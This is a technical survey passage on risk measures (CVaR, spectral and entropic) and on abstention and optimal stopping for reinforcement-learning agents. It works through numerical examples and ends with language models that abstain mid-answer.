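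A *chance constraint* limits the probability of failure directly:

P(Z < f) ≤ δ,

where f is the failure level and δ the highest probability of failure the designer will accept. The agent then usually maximises its mean return among the options that satisfy the limit. With f = 0, it acts in the running example only if p is at most δ and also below 13.3%, so the stricter limit decides. Majumdar and Pavone note that a bound on VaR is the same thing as a chance constraint. They consider such constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for costs that vary in size. If the fallback itself counts as a failure, abstaining breaks the constraint too, and the designer needs another rule for choosing between two unacceptable options.

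### CVaR and spectral risk measures

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. Writing F⁻¹(u) for the quantile at level u,

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(u) du.

At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes in the running example is half failures and half successes, so CVaR is (−50 + 10)/2 = −20. For any α of at least 0.05,

CVaR_α = [0.05 × (−50) + (α − 0.05) × 10] / α = 10 − 3/α.

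The CVaR is 7 at α = 1, where it equals the ordinary mean, and 4 at α = 0.5. It equals the fallback of 2 at α = 0.375, and the agent abstains at any lower α.

The calculation counts only some of the successes as part of the worst tenth. Rockafellar and Uryasev call this splitting the atom, where an atom is a single outcome with positive probability. Two simpler definitions give the wrong value here. The first averages all returns at or below the 0.1 quantile. That quantile is 10, so every return is included and the mean is 7, which would lead an agent to act when it should abstain. The second averages only the returns strictly below the quantile and gives −50.

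CVaR takes account of how bad the worst outcomes are but ignores the size of any gain beyond the worst fraction α. It also gives every outcome within that fraction equal weight. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, introduced a wider family, *spectral risk measures*, which are weighted averages of quantiles:

SRM_φ(Z) = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du.

The weights φ(u) must be non-negative, integrate to 1, and not increase with u, so that worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones. CVaR sets φ to 1/α up to level α and to zero above it. VaR violates the requirement that φ not increase with u, because it puts all its weight on a single quantile and none on worse outcomes.

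In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) equivalently describe a spectral measure as a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, a designer who cares about both ordinary performance and the worst tenth of outcomes could give half the weight to the mean and half to CVaR at 0.1. In the running example, that gives (7 − 20)/2 = −6.5, so the agent abstains.

Acerbi's version for samples sorts the samples from worst to best and applies decreasing weights. The same calculation works on the output of a quantile network. With 20 accurate quantiles, CVaR at 0.1 is the average of the lowest two, −50 and 10. This gives −20, the correct value.

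### The entropic risk measure

The *entropic risk measure* uses every outcome but gives low returns exponentially more weight. Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

ERM_β(Z) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βZ)],

where E is the mean and a larger β means more caution. It approaches the mean as β falls to zero and the worst possible return as β grows. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use the opposite sign, so their cautious agents have a negative β.

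In the running example, the agent acts as long as 0.95e^(−8β) + 0.05e^(52β) is below 1, which holds up to β ≈ 0.032. Granados and Pacheco note that the measure is close to a mean-variance objective. With the sign used here, it is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance when β is small. The mean is 7 and the variance is 171, so this approximation would put the switch to abstaining at β ≈ 0.058. That is nearly twice the true value, because the approximation leaves out terms that are large when a rare loss lies far below the mean.

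The exponential weights can make an unlikely loss outweigh all other outcomes. Suppose acting gains 10 except for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 5,000. At β = 0.032, the entropic value of acting is about −4,570, while CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 9.95. If a designer chose this β for losses of around 50, the agent would almost never accept any chance of losing 5,000.

The right β also depends on the units of reward. Doubling every reward leaves the error threshold unchanged under the mean or CVaR, but at β = 0.032 it lowers the entropic threshold from 5% to about 1.5%. *Entropic value at risk*, which Su and colleagues also study, removes this dependence by maximizing ERM_β(Z) + (log α)/β over all positive β.

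Subtracting the variance from the mean is simpler but can lead to absurd choices. Suppose acting gains either 10 or 20 with equal probability. The mean is 15 and the variance is 25, so the objective is −10, and the agent takes the fallback of 2 even though acting is certain to be better. Majumdar and Pavone use a similar example to argue against mean-variance objectives for robots. If one option is better than another in every outcome, VaR, CVaR and the entropic measure never rank it lower.

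The table compares the rules on the running example.

| Rule | Value of acting at p = 5% | Agent acts if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | 13.3% |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −20 | 1.33% |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.1 | −6.5 | 2.42% |
| Entropic, β = 0.032 | 2.0 | 5.0% |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | −20.5 | 0.30% |
| Mean, with a chance constraint of 1% | 7, but not allowed | 1% |

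### How α scales the error threshold

With a gain g, a loss l and a fallback a between the two outcomes, the CVaR of acting is g − p(g + l)/α whenever p is at most α. This exceeds a when

p < α × (g − a)/(g + l).

If p is greater than α, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains only failures, so CVaR is −l and the agent abstains. The formula also gives abstention here, because its threshold is never higher than α. CVaR at level α therefore multiplies Chow's threshold by α. At α = 0.1, the agent in the running example abstains when the probability of error exceeds 1.33%, instead of 13.3%.

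The scaling follows from a result for classifiers in *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021). If an error costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0, the CVaR of a classifier's cost is its error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. The paper concludes that optimising CVaR gains nothing, because the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the best CVaR. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends this to quantiles, the entropic measure and the mean of any increasing function of the loss. With only two possible costs, the error probability determines the whole cost distribution, and a lower error probability is at least as good under all these criteria.

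Risk measures still matter for abstention despite these results, because a fallback adds a third possible reward. When all actions have the same two possible rewards, caution can change whether the agent acts, but not which action it prefers. For example, if two treatments have the same gain and loss but fail 5% and 8% of the time, no α makes the second one better, but α does affect whether the first is better than referring the patient to a specialist.

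Zhai and colleagues avoid their negative result by choosing a classifier at random from several. In their example, five classifiers are each 90% accurate, and at least four are right on every input. The worst tenth of inputs then has an average error of 0.2, compared with 1 for a single classifier of the same accuracy. The 0.2 figure averages each input's error over the random choice, but each person still receives either a right or a wrong answer. The method therefore spreads the risk of error across people without making errors less common.

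### When a harsher penalty has the same effect

Dividing the gap between success and failure by α has the same effect on the threshold as using CVaR. In the running example the gap is 60, so at α = 0.1 it becomes 600, which means a loss of 590. An agent that maximises its mean return with a loss of 590 acts when p is below 8/600, or 1.33%. The CVaR agent with a loss of 50 has the same threshold, so an observer could not tell the two agents apart from their decisions alone.

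CVaR can also be interpreted as allowing for doubt about the probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone describe a class of risk measures, including CVaR, that each equal the mean under the worst probability distribution in some set. For CVaR at α = 0.1, that set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than ten times as likely as the original does. The 5% probability of error can rise to 50%, which gives the same value of −20. This protects an agent that underestimates p by up to a factor of ten, but an estimate of zero stays zero at any α. If a network has too few quantiles to represent a rare failure, lowering α won't make the agent account for it.

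Maximizing CVaR still matches maximizing the mean with a harsher penalty when acting can fail in several ways, as long as every failure is worse than the fallback and the designer divides each failure's gap from success by α. The two can differ when acting can succeed in more than one way. Suppose acting loses 50 with probability 2%, gains 10 with probability 88% and gains 100 with probability 10%. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of 2 percentage points of failure and 8 of ordinary success, so CVaR is −2 and the CVaR agent abstains. Dividing the gap of 60 between failure and ordinary success by α raises the loss to 590. The mean is then −11.8 + 8.8 + 10 = 7, so the agent that maximizes the mean acts. The chance of gaining 100 makes the mean positive but doesn't affect CVaR, because it lies outside the worst tenth.

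No fixed set of revised rewards reproduces CVaR's choices, because how much a large gain adds to CVaR depends on how likely the other outcomes are. Raising the penalty to 850 would make the mean-maximising agent abstain here too, but it would also lower the agent's threshold in the original task, where the only gain is 10, to 8/860, or 0.93%. The agent would then abstain at a 1.2% probability of error, where the CVaR agent acts. Counting the gain of 100 as only 10 also fails. If acting loses 50 with probability 5% and otherwise gains 100, CVaR at 0.1 is 25 and the agent should act. With a loss of 590 and the gain cut to 10, the mean is −20, so the mean-maximising agent would abstain.

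Ranking options by the entropic measure, by contrast, is the same as ranking them by the mean of −exp(−βZ), so a designer can always replace the measure with a revised reward for the total outcome.

### Expected value or risk aversion

If the rewards are right, there is a strong case for maximising the mean. A loss of 50 is already meant to reflect how bad the failure is compared with a gain of 10, so using CVaR at 0.1 counts the harm again, as if the loss were 590. A designer who thinks 590 is right can enter it as the reward, where other people can see and dispute it.

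Majumdar and Pavone reply that adjusting costs to produce cautious behaviour can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational choices. This objection has force, because a designer who adjusts penalties until the agent looks careful may not know what the final numbers imply in untested situations. Majumdar and Pavone also ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. This objection is weaker, because a mean that included the full cost of a crash would reflect even a small probability of one. The passenger's complaint is about a description that leaves out that cost.

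The case for maximising the mean is also stronger when decisions repeat. Over 100 independent decisions like the one in the running example, acting earns 700 on average, and abstaining earns 200. Even the worst tenth of totals from acting averages about 455. An agent that applies CVaR at 0.1 to each decision separately still abstains every time, so it does worse than an agent that always acts, even when the totals are compared by CVaR at 0.1.

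With only ten decisions, the worst tenth of totals averages about −19, compared with 20 for abstaining, so a cautious person could reasonably abstain. A shared cause of failure would also undo the benefit of repetition. If one flaw in the agent had a 5% chance of making all 100 decisions fail together, the total would be either 1,000 or −5,000, and its CVaR at 0.1 would be −2,000. This is a concern for software because many copies of a program can share the same fault.

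The case for risk aversion is strongest when a loss is irreversible. Someone who loses everything on the third of 100 decisions cannot recover it on the remaining 97. An expected-value objective can account for this if the reward for failure includes everything the agent can no longer earn. This works for a delivery robot whose replacement cost and lost earnings are known. It is much less convincing for a death or a destroyed ecosystem, where people disagree about whether any finite number is right.

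Risk aversion offers only limited protection when the designer has set the penalty too low. Suppose the true loss is 5,000 and the designer wrote 50. CVaR at α = 0.1 lowers the abstention threshold to a 1.33% probability of error, but maximizing the mean with the true loss would put it at 0.16%. At a 1% probability of error, the CVaR agent still acts and loses about 40 on average. Matching the correct threshold would take α ≈ 0.012, and a designer who knew that could have corrected the loss instead.

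The mean is therefore the better default when someone can justify the rewards and the agent will make many independent decisions. CVaR is easier to defend when a few decisions carry most of the risk, or when the designer can say what share of bad outcomes matters but cannot assign a value to each one. Both objectives still require good estimates of rare losses.

### The cost of too much caution

The most risk-averse agent considers only the worst possible outcome. As Majumdar and Pavone point out, a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would never leave the garage. Less extreme risk aversion can have the same result. In the earlier batch of 100 cases, the probability of error was 2% in 60 cases, 10% in 20 and 40% in the other 20. The table shows what happens when the agent applies CVaR to each case.

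| Level α | Error threshold | Abstention rate | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 20% | 648 |
| 0.5 | 6.67% | 40% | 608 |
| 0.1 | 1.33% | 100% | 200 |

At α = 0.5, the agent gives up 40 in expected reward and reduces the expected number of failures from 3.2 to 1.2. Below α = 0.15, its threshold is under 2%, so it abstains on every case. It never fails, but it earns less than a third of the mean-maximising agent's reward.

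The amount of caution also depends on when the agent applies the risk measure. The table assumes that the agent first observes the kind of case. A designer could instead choose a policy in advance to maximise the CVaR of the reward from a random case in the batch. At α = 0.5, acting on only the 2% cases gives a CVaR of 2.16, but acting on the 10% cases as well gives 2.96. Under the first policy, the worst half of outcomes includes 40 rewards of 2 from abstaining. Acting on the 10% cases replaces 20 of these with, on average, 18 rewards of 10 and 2 of −50, which adds 40 to the total for that half. Once the agent observes a 10% case, however, the CVaR of acting on it at the same α is −2, which is lower than the reward of 2 for abstaining, so under the same measure it should abstain.

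## Optimising risk over a sequence of decisions

In the batch of 100 cases, maximising CVaR led to one policy before the agent had seen its case and a different choice afterwards. In a longer task this can happen after every step, because each reward and new state gives the agent new information. An agent that maximises its mean return never faces this conflict.

### Why the mean splits into steps

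The mean return from a state is the mean immediate reward plus the discounted average of the mean returns from the possible next states. Raising the mean return from any one of those next states therefore raises the overall mean, whatever the mean returns from the others, so the agent can find the best action in each state separately, as in Q-learning.

Most risk measures, including CVaR, lack a property that Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call *indifference to mixtures*. Under a measure with this property, a policy that is at least as good as another in every situation the agent may reach is also at least as good before the agent knows which situation it will reach. The mean has this property.

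The entropic risk measure is an exception because the exponential of a sum is a product, so past rewards multiply the utility of every remaining option by the same factor and leave their ranking unchanged. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a proof by Marthe and colleagues that, in tasks of limited length without discounting, exponential utilities are the only expected utilities besides the mean that an agent can optimise state by state without a record of past rewards.

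### A coin toss and a change of mind

Suppose a fair coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 60. The agent then either acts, which gains 10 with probability 95% and loses 50 with probability 5%, or abstains and receives 2. The designer wants to maximise the CVaR of the undiscounted total reward at α = 0.2.

When the agent plans before the toss, its objective depends on the worst 20% of all cases. These all follow a 0, because every total after a 0 is at most 10 and every total after a 60 is at least 10. They make up the worst 40% of the half that follows a 0. At level 0.4, the CVaR of acting is 10 − 3/0.4 = 2.5, compared with 2 for abstaining, so the best plan is to act after a 0. After a 60, the choice does not affect the objective.

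Suppose the coin has paid 0 and the agent recalculates CVaR from that point with α = 0.2. The CVaR of acting is 10 − 3/0.2 = −5, so the agent abstains. It has learned nothing new about the gamble, but it is now considering the worst fifth of only those cases in which the coin paid 0. This conflict between the plan and the later choice is called *time inconsistency*.

With the same numbers, CVaR violates indifference to mixtures. At α = 0.2, abstaining has a higher CVaR than acting both after a 0 (2 against −5) and after a 60 (62 against 55). Yet over the whole task, always acting has a higher CVaR than always abstaining (2.5 against 2).

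A designer can respond in two ways. Static risk keeps the original objective and accepts that later choices will depend on earlier rewards. Iterated risk applies the measure afresh at every step and defines the value of an action to match:

D(s, u) = CVaR_α[R + γ max D(S′, ·)].

In the coin example, an agent with iterated risk abstains in both branches. Its value at the start is the CVaR of receiving 2 or 62, which is 2. Its plan never conflicts with its later choices, because it uses the same rule throughout. But this value is generally not the CVaR of the total, so it is harder to interpret. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, explain that iterated risk assumes a worst case can occur at each step, while static risk limits the worst cases over a whole episode.

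### A per-step rule that can miss both targets

In a simple risk-sensitive version of distributional reinforcement learning, the agent picks the action in each state whose learned return distribution has the highest CVaR. It uses the same rule to choose the next action U′ in the distributional Bellman update. Lim and Malik (*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, 2022) proved that this rule can converge to neither the static nor the iterated optimum.

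The rule mixes the iterated and static objectives. It recomputes CVaR at each step to choose an action, as in the iterated objective, but its update passes back the whole return distribution instead of a single risk-adjusted value. One step earlier, the agent therefore computes the static CVaR of a policy whose later actions it chose using the CVaR at each later step.

Lim and Malik's proof uses two small tasks. With α = 0.2, suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.05, much like a small abstention reward, and a gamble that gives 1 unless two misfortunes happen in a row. Each misfortune has a probability of 30%, so the gamble gives nothing in 9% of cases.

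Suppose the agent must choose before either misfortune can happen. Under iterated risk, the gamble is worth 0 because the 30% chance of misfortune at each step covers the worst fifth of outcomes, so the optimal choice is to take the 0.05. An agent using the per-step rule learns the gamble's full distribution, calculates a CVaR of 1 − 0.09/0.2 = 0.55, and gambles.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses only if the first misfortune has happened, and otherwise receives 1. The gamble now fails with probability 30%, so its CVaR computed from that point is 0, and under the per-step rule the agent abstains and takes the 0.05. Measured from the start, this policy has a static CVaR of 0.05, whereas gambling would have given 0.55, so the agent abstains where the static optimum is to act. A lack of memory doesn't cause this mistake, since there is only one decision and the agent always reaches it with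 the same past reward.

Lim and Malik also compared the rules on a task with three decisions in a row and γ = 0.9. Each decision was between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. Among policies that don't depend on past rewards, the best one takes the riskier reward every time when α is above about 0.63, and the safer one every time when α is below about 0.62. The per-step rule switches to the safer reward at the last decision when α is below about 0.83. This is too cautious when α is between about 0.63 and 0.83, because the rule doesn't account for how the earlier rewards can offset a bad final one.

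### Recording past rewards

An agent can optimise static CVaR if it keeps a record of what it has already received. The method starts from another way to write CVaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − Z)₊] }.

Here b is a target, and (b − Z)₊ is the *shortfall*, the amount by which the return falls below the target, or zero if it doesn't. The best target is the α-quantile of the return. In the coin example, acting after a 0 with a target of 10 gives an expected shortfall of 0.025 × 60 = 1.5, so the formula gives 10 − 1.5/0.2 = 2.5, as before.

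For a fixed target, maximising CVaR means minimising the expected shortfall. An expected shortfall is an average, so it splits into steps as long as the agent knows how much of the target remains. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott developed this approach in 2011. It works as follows:

1. The agent adds the remaining target b to the environment's state, which gives the augmented state.
2. After each reward r, it replaces b with (b − r)/γ. It divides by γ because later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, making up a shortfall of 9 takes a reward of 10 one step later.
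3. It picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the current b.
4. An outer step chooses the initial target that gives the highest CVaR.

In the coin example, the initial target is 10. After an outcome of 0, the target is still 10, and the expected shortfall is 0.05 × 60 = 3 for acting and 8 for abstaining, so the agent acts. After an outcome of 60, the remaining target is −50. Neither choice can fall short of that, so they tie with an expected shortfall of 0.

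The outer step can get stuck on a worse policy. One way to carry it out is to find the best policy for the current target, reset the target to the α-quantile of that policy's returns, and repeat. Suppose the target starts at 2. After a 0, abstaining has no shortfall and acting has an expected shortfall of 0.05 × 52 = 2.6, so the agent abstains. The 0.2-quantile of its total is then 2, so the target does not change and the procedure never finds the better policy at a target of 10. Searching over many initial targets avoids this, but it requires knowing the best policy for each one.

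Lim and Malik propose a version that requires only small changes to QR-DQN. The network still learns one return distribution for each state and action, and doesn't receive b as an input. At the start, the agent picks the action with the highest CVaR and sets b to the α-quantile of that action's distribution. It then updates b and minimises the expected shortfall, as in steps 2 and 3. During training, it stores b with each transition, and the modified Bellman operator selects the next action by its expected shortfall below (b − r)/γ instead of its CVaR.

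This corrects the agent's choice in the second of the two small tasks. The target starts at 1 and stays at 1 after the first misfortune. The expected shortfall is then 0.3 for the gamble and 0.95 for the guaranteed 0.05, so the agent gambles. But one distribution per state is enough only if the best action in a state doesn't depend on past rewards. Even then, Lim and Malik leave open whether learning always reaches the optimum.

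They tested the method on a stopping problem, where the holder of a stock option decides each day whether to exercise it for a known payoff or keep it. They trained agents on simulated prices fitted to ten large American stocks from 2005 to 2015, then tested them on real prices from 2016 to 2019. The modified rule achieved a higher CVaR than the per-step rule at various levels of α, with the largest advantage at low α. The real-price test used only ten stretches of 100 days, all from the same four years. In the Atari game Asterix, at α = 0.25, the modified rule also had the better CVaR overall across three training runs. The per-step rule did worse there, even on CVaR, than an agent that maximised the mean.

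### Stock augmentation and DηN

Ávila Pires and colleagues develop the full version, in which the return distribution depends on the record as well as the state. Their record, called the *stock* c, is the remaining target with its sign reversed, so its update is c ← (c + r)/γ. The agent picks the action with the highest average of f(c + G), where G is the return still to come and f is a function the designer chooses. Setting f(x) = min(x, 0) penalises shortfalls, as CVaR requires, while f(x) = −|x| makes the agent aim for an exact total.

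Their method is a form of dynamic programming, which computes the best policy by working back from later states to earlier ones. It produces return distributions for every starting stock. For CVaR, the agent then searches a grid of starting stocks and uses the one with the highest estimated CVaR. The designer can therefore change α without retraining.

The network version, DηN (pronounced "din"), is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input. Ávila Pires and colleagues found it essential to start training episodes from randomly chosen stocks, so that the network learned about many different targets. In one test, the agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid in which one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1, and it had to finish with a specified total reward. Over 30 training runs, agents with a target of 7 averaged 6.95. The averages for targets of 3, −2 and −8 were 3.00, −1.85 and −7.87. These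 results show that the network can use the stock to control its total, but nothing in this grid was random, so they don't test its handling of risk.

In a second grid, one exit gave a guaranteed reward of 1, while another gave 3 but lay behind cells that subtracted 2 half the time. The agents took the guaranteed exit at low α and chose the risky one more often as α rose. However, an unlucky run on the risky route still totalled 1 before discounting, the same as the guaranteed exit, so a cautious agent lost almost nothing by choosing wrongly.

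In some episodes the agent finished with 0, which is worse than using either exit. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace this to errors in the estimated distributions. If the grid search picks too easy a target, every action appears to have no shortfall, and the agent chooses at random. While it wanders, dividing by γ keeps enlarging the remaining target until no future reward can meet it. The coin example has the same kind of tie after a 60, so an agent that breaks ties at random would abstain half the time, although acting earns 5 more on average and leaves the static CVaR unchanged.

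### Static spectral measures

Moghimi and Ku extend the augmented state to spectral risk measures, which can combine CVaR with the mean. Weighting the mean and CVaR at 0.2 equally would break the tie after a 60 in favour of acting. A spectral measure can involve many targets, one for each CVaR in the mixture. The agent therefore records its discounted reward so far and the current discount factor, and uses them to calculate its distance from every target. It chooses the action with the smallest weighted sum of expected shortfalls.

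The outer step uses a formula to reset all the targets at once to the quantiles of the learned return distribution at the start of the task. This takes much less computation than searching over every combination of targets, but the same kind of alternation gets stuck in the coin example. The paper therefore guarantees only that the objective never falls from one round to the next, not that it reaches the best possible value.

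One experiment involved trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average. The table shows results averaged over several training runs, and higher numbers are better in every column.

| Objective during training | Mean return | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (QR-DQN) | 1.40 | −0.24 | −1.76 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| Per-step CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.14 | −0.36 |
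| Static CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
| Per-step CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Half mean, half static CVaR at 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |

At α = 0.5, the static method did clearly better on the measure it was meant to optimise, scoring 0.27 against 0.14 (standard deviations 0.03 and 0.04). At α = 0.2, the per-step rule had a slightly better CVaR but a lower mean return. Training on the mixed objective kept most of the mean return and gave a far better CVaR than QR-DQN. But the per-step agent at α = 0.5 scored about as well on that mixed measure (0.23 against 0.22) without being trained on it. So the per-step rule can work well in practice, even though it does not optimise a clear objective.

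In a harder test, agents landed a simulated spacecraft in wind, and the results varied too much to rank the methods. At α = 0.5, the static method's CVaR was 4.1 (standard deviation 12.6) and the per-step rule's was −1.3 (standard deviation 29.3).

### Past luck and the point of abstention

Under static risk, the agent's effective CVaR level changes during the task. Moghimi and Ku show how to calculate it from the learned distributions. The new level is the probability, given what has happened so far, that the total will be among the worst fraction α of all totals. In the coin example with α = 0.2, the level is 0.4 after a 0 and zero after a 60. The levels always average to α, so the agent can be less cautious in one branch only by being more cautious in another.

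Using CVaR multiplies the error threshold, the probability of error above which the agent abstains, by the CVaR level. The table shows this threshold.

| Objective | After a 0 | After a 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Static, α = 0.2 | 5.3% | No effect on the objective |
| Static, α = 0.6 | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| Iterated, α = 0.2 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Iterated, α = 0.6 | 8% | 8% |

Under static risk, good luck can make an agent take more risks or fewer. Lim and Malik write that an agent can take more risks once it has collected enough reward, while Moghimi and Ku write that it becomes more cautious after favourable events. At α = 0.2, winning 60 keeps the total out of the worst fifth whatever the agent does next, so it can gamble. At α = 0.6, some totals after a 60 still belong to the worst 60%, and the agent protects them by abstaining when the probability of error is 5%. After a 0, every total belongs to the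 worst 60%, so the agent maximises the mean and acts.

Luck depends on the state the agent reaches as well as the rewards it has received. In a worked example from Moghimi and Ku, an initial level of 0.4 becomes 0.5 in one state and 0.25 in another, although the agent received the same reward on the way to both. The levels differ because the likely future rewards differ between the two states, and so does the chance that the total reward will fall in the worst 40%.

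Past rewards don't affect choices under iterated risk, because adding 60 to every option leaves their order unchanged. But caution can accumulate over a sequence, as it did for the agent that applied CVaR separately to each of 100 independent decisions and abstained every time. The total deduction for risk grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the spread of the total reward grows only with the square root of that number, because independent gains and losses partly cancel.

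Iterated risk can be less cautious than static risk when gains at one step cannot offset losses at another. For example, a task might have ten steps, each with a 0.5% chance of a failure that ends the task with a loss of 50, and a reward of 10 for finishing. At α = 0.2, the task's value is about −3.4 under iterated risk and about −4.7 under static risk. A designer could raise α to offset excessive caution in a long task, but the right adjustment depends on how the risks combine across steps.

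Iterated risk can still help in planning. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to tree search, in which a program simulates many possible futures from the current state before choosing an action. The paper's two algorithms store a return distribution for each action but only a single CVaR-based value for each state. The five test tasks offered a safe option and a riskier one, such as a maze with a short path past a guard and a longer, safe path. Both algorithms had better returns in the worst cases and fewer catastrophic outcomes than planners that stored only average values.

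The algorithms optimised iterated CVaR, but Trinh and colleagues measured those returns by static CVaR, so an agent can improve static CVaR while optimising the iterated form. But all the competing planners ignored risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether optimising iterated risk works better than optimising static risk.

Static risk is the natural choice when someone cares about a single total, such as a fund's annual profit, but it is a poor fit when one episode covers several people with separate interests. If a hospital program treated a day's patients as one episode, its decision to refer the last patient to a doctor could depend on how the earlier patients had fared. Using iterated risk or treating each patient as a separate episode would avoid this.

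## Abstention as an action that ends the task

An agent that may abstain at any point in a task can take one more step, look at the result and then decide whether to abstain. The value of continuing includes this later choice. A rule that compares abstaining now only with finishing the task leaves it out and will make the agent stop too soon.

### The optimal stopping equation

Suppose every state offers one extra action, which ends the task and pays a fixed abstention reward a. The value of a state under the best policy is then

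V(s) = max{ a, max over u of E[R + γV(S′)] },

where u ranges over the ordinary actions. V(S′) is itself a maximum that includes a, so the equation already counts the chance to abstain later. In a task of limited length, one can solve it by starting at the last step and working backwards. Q-learning also needs no change, because the "best value in the new state" in its update then includes a. The equation does assume that abstaining ends the task, so it doesn't cover an agent that hands over control and later takes it back.

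In the running example, acting gains 10 or loses 50 and abstaining gains 2. Suppose the agent can also run a test that reduces its reward by 1 and shows for certain whether acting would fail. With a 20% probability of error, acting is worth −2 on average. Testing and then acting regardless of the result is worth −3. But testing, then acting after a good result and abstaining after a bad one, is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 1 = 7.4. The option to abstain after the test accounts for the whole difference of 10.4 between the two testing strategies.

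The option to test replaces the single error threshold of 13.3% with two. Testing is worth 9 − 8p, so the agent should act without a test if p is below 1.9%, test if p is between 1.9% and 87.5%, and abstain immediately only if p is above 87.5%. An agent that kept the old threshold would abstain when p is 20% and earn 5.4 less on average than if it had tested.

Probability theorists have studied such problems for decades, with uses such as selling an asset or replacing a machine. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, apply the theory to language models that repeatedly revise their own code. In their version, stopping pays according to the quality of the current code instead of a fixed fallback, and each revision costs c:

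V_k(x) = max{ g(x), −c + E[V_{k+1}(next score)] }.

Three models each made ten revisions on each of 50 programming tasks, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four. When returns diminish like this, the optimal rule is simply to stop once the score passes a threshold.

A common shortcut is to continue only if the expected gain from the next step alone covers its cost. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) splits the advantage of continuing into the net gain from the next step and an option value for everything the agent may do afterwards. Because the option value is never negative, ignoring it can make the agent stop too early but never too late.

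Discounting also penalizes waiting. In *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026), waiting one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the program's chance of a good action by a factor of at least 1/γ. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, a 60% chance has to rise to at least 63.2%.

### Stopping under iterated risk

Under iterated risk, CVaR replaces the mean at every step:

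D(s) = max{ a, max over u of CVaR_α[R + γD(S′)] }.

In the testing example, each option has only two outcomes, so CVaR multiplies both thresholds by α, as it did for a single decision. At α = 0.1, the agent acts without a test if p is below 0.19%, tests if p is between 0.19% and 8.75%, and abstains above that. Compared with an agent that maximises the mean, it tests more often when failure is unlikely and less often when failure is likely. When p is 20%, it abstains without testing, because the worst tenth of outcomes from testing are all bad results, which leave it with 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the 2 it gets by abstaining at once.

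*Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) derives the same kind of equation for a broad class of risk measures, with costs in place of rewards. In one example, a house buyer sees a new random price each period, pays rent while waiting and must buy by a deadline. The best policy is still to buy when the price is below a threshold for that period. If the risk measure never assigns a random cost a value below its mean, as with CVaR and the entropic measure, the threshold is at least as high as for a buyer who minimises expected cost. The cautious buyer therefore buys at the same time or sooner, because only today's price is certain. *Optimal Stopping for Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2009) treats a continuous-time version in which a penalised worst case over many probability models replaces the mean.

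### Abstaining in the middle of an answer

A large language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models first write a *chain of thought*, a long run of intermediate reasoning that may still end in a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats each token as an action and adds an abstention action that ends the response. A finished response gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Abstaining gets a reward of *a*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the value of passing the question to a person or a stronger model.

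V is the value of an unfinished response under the original model, which never abstains. With these rewards, V equals the probability that the finished answer will be right, given the text so far. The program checks V before every token and abstains as soon as V falls below a. This applies Chow's rule with c = 1 − a at every token, because V is below a exactly when the probability of error exceeds 1 − a.

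Raising a makes the program abstain more often. Selective accuracy also rises in the experiments, although the paper's text states that lowering a increases it.

The proofs assume that V is known exactly. If it is, the rule's average reward is at least a and at least that of the original model. It is strictly higher than the original model's if there is any chance of reaching a point where V is below a. These results hold for any language model, however poor, and also when the objective penalizes differences from a reference model, as common training methods do. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. Wherever the rule abstains, it replaces a continuation worth less than a with a itself, and it leaves the text unchanged everywhere else.

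Davidov and colleagues also bound the size of the gain. With the penalty set to zero, suppose that no single token changes V by more than L. Then

gain ≤ α₁a + (α − α₁)L,

where α is here the abstention rate and α₁ is the share of questions on which the program abstains before writing anything. When the program abstains later on, V was at least a one token earlier, so it cannot have fallen more than L below a. If a = 0.5, L = 0.1 and the program abstains on 40% of questions, a quarter of them at the start, the gain is at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08.

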